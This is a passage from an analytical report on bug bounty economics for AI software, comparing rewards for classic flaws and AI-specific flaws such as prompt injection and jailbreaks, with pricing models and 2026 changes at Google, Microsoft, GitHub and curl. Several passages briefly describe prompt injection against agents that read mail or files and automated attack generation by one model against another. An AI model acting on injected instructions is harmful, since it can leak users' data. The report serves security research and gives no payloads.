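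The table compares the severity of the AI flaws with all flaws in NVD for 2022, and adds HackerOne's usual minimum rewards.

| Severity | AI software on huntr | NVD, 2022 | HackerOne's usual minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 23.6% | 24.6% together with high | $5,000 |
| High | 48.6% | Included above | $2,000 |
| Medium | 25.7% | 60.7% | $750 |
| Low | 2.1% | 14.7% | $200 |

Nearly three quarters of the AI flaws were high or critical, against a quarter in NVD. A programme that used HackerOne's minimums and made no distinction between AI and other software would pay the huntr flaws an average of:

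0.236 × $5,000 + 0.486 × $2,000 + 0.257 × $750 + 0.021 × $200 = $2,349

The poster doesn't separate high from critical in the NVD figures. If they divide in the same proportion as on huntr, 8.0% are critical and 16.6% are high, and the average becomes:

0.080 × $5,000 + 0.166 × $2,000 + 0.607 × $750 + 0.147 × $200 = $1,217

The difference in severity alone would nearly double average pay. A researcher who held severity constant would find no premium at all.

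Whether AI software really has more severe flaws is less certain. The huntr sample consists of publicly disclosed bounty reports, while NVD covers flaws from every source, and different people rated the two sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers stress certain impacts to qualify for a reward, which may also be true here. But bounty reports don't always skew towards high severity. On HackerOne, 28% of valid reports in 2025 (23,700 of 84,900) were high or critical, close to the NVD share.

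Ayala and Garcia also found, "upon initial inspection", that flaws in AI software earn higher bounties than others. They give no amounts and had not yet tested the difference statistically. Their AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025, and the others from the two years before that, mostly under huntr's previous owner. Huntr now pays more for AI reports than it used to pay for general open-source ones, so the finding may reflect one platform's change of policy.

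The poster is mainly evidence about classic flaws in AI software, because the most common flaws in its sample are not specific to AI. The top five types are path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder), improper access control, denial of service, command injection and stored cross-site scripting.

A higher reward per accepted flaw might not mean more money for the same work either, because a larger share of the AI reports than of the other reports was marked "informative" or "not applicable".

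### The answer for each kind of AI bug

A classic flaw sometimes pays more in an AI product than elsewhere. Rewards are higher at huntr, and Microsoft offers $30,000 for critical code injection in consumer Copilot, compared with $20,000 in its business applications. But Google pays ordinary rates for flaws that don't involve the model, which it handles under its ordinary programme. The evidence for a premium is weak because it comes from a few programmes and doesn't include huntr's amounts.

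A general premium for AI-specific flaws is unlikely. The evidence on list prices is moderately strong, since the company tables and the count of 33 programmes both show that most programmes pay no more for these flaws. Some do pay more, and a researcher who can choose where to look could earn well from those programmes. The evidence on what researchers are actually paid is poor, and HackerOne's 42% rise is consistent with either a premium or a discount.

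Most content issues earn nothing, because programmes' published rules exclude them. Jailbreak contests are the exception, with prizes of up to $50,000. That is more than most programmes offer for a critical classic flaw, but the target is narrow and few people reach it. Jailbreaks have no severity rating, so they can't be compared with classic flaws of equal severity.

The bounty for a bug found by AI depends on the flaw itself. HackerOne's data on "hackbots", agents that find and report flaws on their own, suggest that they have tended to find low-paying ones. Hackbots submitted more than 560 valid reports in the year to June 2025, and according to Williams, 78% of these were for cross-site scripting. That type of flaw earned an average of $635 per valid report on the platform, a third less than the overall average.

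People who use AI as an assistant may earn more. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said AI had led them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, according to Zorz. These answers are self-reported, and HackerOne has not compared them with the researchers' earnings.

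## Why would a programme pay extra for AI flaws, and what pushes prices down?

A programme has reason to pay extra for AI-specific flaws if they take longer to find than classic flaws or could cost the company more. It has reason to pay less if it can't properly fix them or already knows about them. In 2026 a surge in bugs found by AI also pushed down many rewards for classic flaws, which can make rewards for AI-specific flaws look higher by comparison even where they haven't changed.

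### A bounty as a price for time

Someone who hunts bugs for a living has to cover the hours spent on searches that find nothing. Expected pay per hour is the reward times the chance of earning it, divided by the hours of work. Suppose a classic flaw pays $2,000, and a researcher who spends 20 hours looking has a 50% chance of earning the reward:

0.5 × $2,000 ÷ 20 = $50 an hour

An AI-specific flaw takes 40 hours, with a 20% chance of success. To match $50 an hour, it must pay:

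$50 × 40 ÷ 0.2 = $10,000

That is five times as much, although the calculation takes no account of the damage either flaw could do. Now suppose an AI tool cuts the search for the classic flaw to 2 hours. The reward needed falls to:

$50 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $200

These figures are the least that would make the search worthwhile. A company should pay no more than the report saves it, so a harmless flaw that takes 200 hours to find still won't earn much.

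Real searches are harder to price because nobody knows the odds beforehand. In UNSW BusinessThink's *When computer hackers turn out to be the good guys*, a full-time bounty hunter named Shah describes earning $1,500 for getting into a PayPal internal network in eight hours, or about $188 an hour. Shah adds that a researcher can also spend many hours finding nothing. If three eight-hour searches failed for every one that paid $1,500, the rate would fall to about $47 an hour.

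### Do higher rewards bring in more reports?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated how rewards affect the number of valid reports, using HackerOne records of more than 50,000 such reports from August 2014 to January 2020. For the median programme, a 10% rise in rewards brought in only 1% to 2% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). That programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its rewards would have added about half a report a month.

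Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers care largely about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. They think their estimate is probably too low because they had no data on severity. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can run a programme on small rewards.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study with a cleaner test. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least important sites unchanged. The study compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months starting that July, counting distinct flaws and using the amounts Google actually paid.

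| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5, 4.7 | $5,064, $13,017 | 1.34 |

The overall figure is close to Sridhar and Ng's. The response was much stronger for exceptional reports and for flaws on Google's most sensitive sites, but both estimates rest on a few reports a month and are very imprecise. High severity by itself made little difference.

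Higher rewards are an expensive way to get more reports, because the company also pays the new rate for flaws it would have received anyway. Google's monthly bill, calculated by multiplying the averages in the table, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each of the 13 additional flaws, although the later flaws were more valuable on average.

The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive, and existing researchers turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to price, while people who stumble on a flaw mostly don't. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) similarly separates experts from non-experts in its theoretical model.

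If AI-specific flaws follow the same pattern, a premium would help most with flaws that only experts can find. Neither study estimated an elasticity for AI-specific flaws. Most of the second study's researchers work at Google, and they warn that other events in 2024 could have affected the results.

### Scarce skills

Adobe justifies its AI tier by saying that the work requires specialised expertise. In the model, scarce skills raise the hourly rate. If the people who can find the AI-specific flaw could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, the programme would have to offer $20,000 instead of $10,000.

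The evidence that skilled people are worth paying for concerns security research in general. Sridhar and Ng cite data showing that the top 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. HackerOne's programme managers told them that the best hackers are the most sensitive to price, which fits Google's experience in 2024.

It is much less clear whether AI skills are even scarcer. Anyone can type instructions into a chatbot, but proving that hidden text makes an agent leak another user's files takes more knowledge. Companies can also train more people. Microsoft trained nearly 100 researchers around its first Zero Day Quest contest, and its own AI testers led sessions on AI bug hunting. If such training works, it weakens the case for a lasting premium.

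### Agents with access to everything

An attacker can gain a lot from one successful prompt injection against an agent that can read mail, open files and make payments. This raises the maximum a company should be willing to pay for such a flaw. In 2024, Google more than tripled the top reward for flaws on its most sensitive sites but did not raise it for its least important ones, which shows that it priced flaws by what they let an attacker reach.

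But the argument better supports a high price for AI-specific flaws than a premium over classic ones. A broken access check that exposes the same mailbox does the same damage, so the company should value the two reports equally. Wide access justifies a premium only if the agent can reach things that no classic flaw in the product could expose.

### Attention for new products

Companies also use rewards to steer researchers towards newly launched products. Google (2026) says its separate AI programme shows the field's importance and gives researchers more clarity about scope and rewards. Microsoft widened its Copilot programme partly to encourage broader participation. According to iTnews' *Microsoft raises Zero Day Quest bug bounties to US$5 million*, the company's 50% bonus for critical flaws applied to specific scenarios, so Microsoft could direct researchers' attention to those scenarios.

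Some evidence suggests that new programmes that pay well draw researchers away from others. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of public bounty programmes, found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones paid more, but the effect was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect from the number of new programmes.

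A new product may not need a premium, though, because nobody has yet reported its easy flaws. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. In the model, easier flaws take fewer hours to find and offer better odds of success, and both lower the reward needed. Wang and colleagues give an example from Google's abuse programme, which added AI products in 2025. The programmes they had used for comparison received more exceptional reports, and most of the additional ones concerned those AI products.

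Google's live hacking events don't show a clear AI premium either. An event in Las Vegas paid an average of $4,900 a report, and one in Mexico City that covered AI, Android and cloud products paid an average of $5,300. Both averages were close to that of the AI event in Tokyo, and only the cloud event paid much more.

A launch bonus makes most sense while researchers are still learning how a product works. Microsoft's AI rewards for Copilot doubled in late 2024 and later fell below their original level, which would fit that explanation, but Microsoft hasn't given its reason.

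### Reports that staff may not accept

A researcher who finds a prompt injection can still go unpaid if staff fail to reproduce it. Suppose the 20% chance in the model combines a 40% chance of finding the flaw with a 50% chance that staff confirm it. If staff could confirm 90% of such reports, the researcher's overall chance would rise to 36%, and the reward needed would fall:

$50 × 40 ÷ 0.36 = $5,556

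Better testing could therefore save this company almost half the reward. A premium would compensate researchers for the risk, but companies more often make researchers bear it. For example, OpenAI requires certain attacks to work half the time, and Microsoft pays a tenth of the full reward for an incomplete report.

In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, replaced its reward ranges with a fixed sum for each severity level because it thought the ranges left researchers unsure how much they would be paid and created extra work for staff. The change covers all flaws, but it would help most where severity is hard to predict.

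### Rival buyers

Companies known as exploit brokers buy flaws to resell rather than fix. Wang and colleagues say brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower selection of flaws. A researcher willing to sell to either has little reason to accept a small bounty.

Sridhar and Ng found possible evidence of this competition. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the comparison group. One explanation is that criminals can easily make money from flaws in banks, so some hackers don't report them. Another is that banks have better security. The data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

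Outbidding a rival also doesn't guarantee that attackers lose access to the flaw. Sophos paid a pseudonymous researcher $20,000 for a firewall flaw in 2022 and later discovered that attackers had been using it before the report arrived. The company still needed to know about the flaw, and it lacks the evidence to connect the researcher with the attacks.

These examples all concern classic flaws. Competition from brokers is probably weaker for prompt injection in an online assistant, because the company can change the model or its filters without waiting for customers to install anything. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak that way. An attack a broker buys might therefore stop working the next day, whereas a flaw in a phone can stay useful until the owner updates the phone.

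### When a report buys only a partial fix

A company gets less for its money when it can't remove the flaw. Take the earlier attack that works 5% of the time, with an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, and suppose that a successful attack would cost the company $20,000 in total. A complete fix would prevent an expected loss of:

0.994 × $20,000 = $19,880

A filter that cuts the success rate to 1% lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99.4% to 63.4%. It saves:

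(0.994 − 0.634) × $20,000 = $7,200

The researcher in the model needs $10,000 to look for this flaw. That bounty is a bargain for the company if a complete fix is available, but the company should refuse to pay it if only the filter is available. In that case, the flaw is likely to go unreported unless someone finds it by accident or for fun.

The calculation undervalues a report that leads the company to a broader defence, such as stopping an agent from sending files to new addresses. That defence could be worth more than fixing one classic flaw. But a programme can't know in advance which reports will have this effect, so discretionary bonuses suit such reports better than a high list price.

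### Variants and flaws the company already knows about

Once a researcher has found one wording of an attack that works, finding another may be easy. If a new variant takes an hour and has a 50% chance of success, a $100 reward is enough to pay an average of $50 an hour. Paying $10,000 for every variant would encourage researchers to reword old attacks instead of looking for new ones.

Google merges flaws in its records when they have the same underlying cause. This is easier for classic flaws, which engineers can trace to faulty code, than for AI flaws, because many different sentences can mislead the same model. Classic flaws can come in large batches too. Sophos quotes Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd as saying that hackers now find one way round an access check and use AI to apply it across a customer's systems. Flaws that once took years to surface can appear within days.

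Companies also decline to pay for flaws they already know about. Under its published rules, Google closes a report if its staff found the problem first and are already working on it, and Microsoft excludes kinds of flaw for which it is preparing a broad defence. Refusing to pay looks sensible because such reports tell the company little, but it makes the work riskier for researchers. If the company already knows about half of the AI-specific flaws that researchers would report, the chance of payment in the model drops from 20% to 10%, and the reward needed doubles to $20,000. A programme that excludes more reports without raising its rewards should expect professionals to look elsewhere.

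This risk is likely to grow because companies can use AI to search their own products. Sophos points out that a vendor of closed-source software has source code and test systems that outsiders lack.

### How AI-found bugs changed prices in 2026

Most of the price changes in 2026 concerned classic flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards researchers for finding flaws in open-source software, cut its reward for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257 and also stopped accepting reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* attributes the pause to an influx of AI-assisted research. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) notes that HackerOne's statements don't make clear whether the problem was careless reports or too many good ones to pay for and fix.

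Both problems appeared at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose bounties the fund had paid for years. From April 2019 the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, an average of just over $1,150. The share of reports that were genuine fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

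The cost of checking reports explains why a small programme might do this. If each report takes two hours to check and staff time costs $100 an hour, the cost per genuine flaw is:

at 15% genuine: 2 × $100 ÷ 0.15 = $1,333

at 5% genuine: 2 × $100 ÷ 0.05 = $4,000

On these assumed costs, checking had become more expensive than the bounty. But money alone can't explain the bad reports. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those for Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable increase.

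Reports to curl fell sharply at first. A few months later, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se) that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that their quality was higher than ever. Researchers were sending these reports without being paid, as the model predicts when a search takes almost no time and people also want the credit. The confirmed flaws of recent years have all been of low or medium severity, so curl's experience doesn't show that researchers would report critical ones for free. The project is now short of people to check and fix the flaws, and paying for more reports would make that shortage worse.

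GitHub kept paying but divided researchers into two groups. For reports made from 27 July 2026, it pays the following.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |

GitHub pays invited researchers three to four times as much as others for a flaw of the same severity, so it is evidently paying for their record as well as the flaw. Researchers qualify for an invitation with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings, so a newcomer's early reports are worth more than their public prices. GitHub also limits newcomers to a few reports until they have a track record, which it says will reduce low-effort and AI-generated submissions.

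Google raised some rewards and cut others. The top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes lasting control of the security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the owner. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that the programme now favours flaws that automated tools struggle to detect. For Chrome, the base reward for a memory-safety flaw (an error in how a program uses memory) is now $500 before any multipliers, and researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of what they were. A complete attack on Chrome can still earn $250,000.

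Google also changed what it pays for in a Chrome report. Part of the old reward was for the write-up, but AI can now produce a long one with almost no effort, and Google's own tools can explain a bug and suggest a fix. Google therefore wants a short report with proof that the bug exists. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, describes the flaws Google now favours as "AI-resistant".

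AI has not made every classic flaw cheaper. The Android rewards and OpenAI's November increase are both exceptions. Sophos argues that programmes should reward "the work AI can't yet do cheaply", and Google's new prices broadly follow that principle. Under it, an AI-specific flaw would deserve a premium only while it remained hard for AI tools to find.

### Microsoft's falling average

Microsoft's yearly totals, which cover all its software, show how much the average reward has changed. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *Hunting bugs for Microsoft could make for a seriously lucrative career*, TechSpot's *Microsoft awarded $13.6 million to security researchers via bug bounty programs*, SecurityWeek, Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* and eSecurity Planet. Each average is the year's total rewards divided by the number of eligible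 reports.

| Year to June | Total rewards | Eligible reports | Researchers | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $13.7 million | 1,226 | 327 | $11,200 |
| 2021 | $13.6 million | 1,261 | 341 | $10,800 |
| 2024 | $16.6 million | More than 1,300 | 343 | Under $12,800 |
| 2025 | $17 million | 1,469 | 344 | $11,600 |
| 2026 | Over $20 million | 2,531 | 562 | $7,900 |

The average reward stayed near or above $11,000 in the earlier years shown, then fell by 32% in one year because reports rose by 72% while total rewards rose by 18%.

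AI is one likely cause of the rise in reports. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft credited the rise to wider use of AI tools and more participants. Reports per researcher barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.5, so most of the increase came with the 218 additional researchers. AI may have helped beginners find their first eligible flaws more than it sped up regular participants, though the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

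A large number of reports of minor flaws could have caused the fall without any change to Microsoft's reward tables. If 1,469 of the reports in the latest year had still averaged $11,600, the other 1,062 would have needed to average only about $2,800 to produce the new total.

Some of the extra reports came in under the "In scope by default" policy, which widened Microsoft's bounties in December 2025. ITPro counts more than 300 of them, so the $800,000 or more that they earned works out at roughly $2,700 each. Without them, the average would have been:

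($20,000,000 − $800,000) ÷ (2,531 − 300) = $8,606

The wider scope therefore accounts for about a fifth of the fall. The lower payments for incomplete reports didn't contribute, because Microsoft introduced them after the year had ended. The rest could come from easier flaws, less severe flaws, weaker reports or lower list prices in some programmes, but Microsoft hasn't published a breakdown.

Google's data give another reason not to infer prices from average rewards. In the two programmes that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, the average reward rose by 76% between the two periods, although Google had not changed the programmes' reward tables.

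### A premium without a pay rise

An AI-specific flaw can become relatively well paid because rewards for other flaws fall. In the model, the AI-specific flaw needs a $10,000 reward both before and after automation, while the reward for the classic flaw falls from $2,000 to $200. The AI reward therefore goes from five times the classic reward to 50 times.

Microsoft's figures show a milder version of this pattern. Its list price for a critical prompt injection in consumer Copilot is $8,000. That would have been 31% below the company's average reward in the year to June 2025 and 1% above it the following year, because the average fell. A researcher choosing what to work on next would have a real reason to prefer the AI-specific flaw if finding it still took about as long as before and classic flaws had become harder to get paid for.

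That advantage lasts only while automation helps more with classic flaws than with AI-specific ones. Companies and researchers can also automate the search for prompt injections by having one model write thousands of attacks and test them on another. If this cut the time needed to search the model from 40 hours to 4, a $1,000 reward would be enough, and the AI-specific flaw would again pay five times as much as the classic one.
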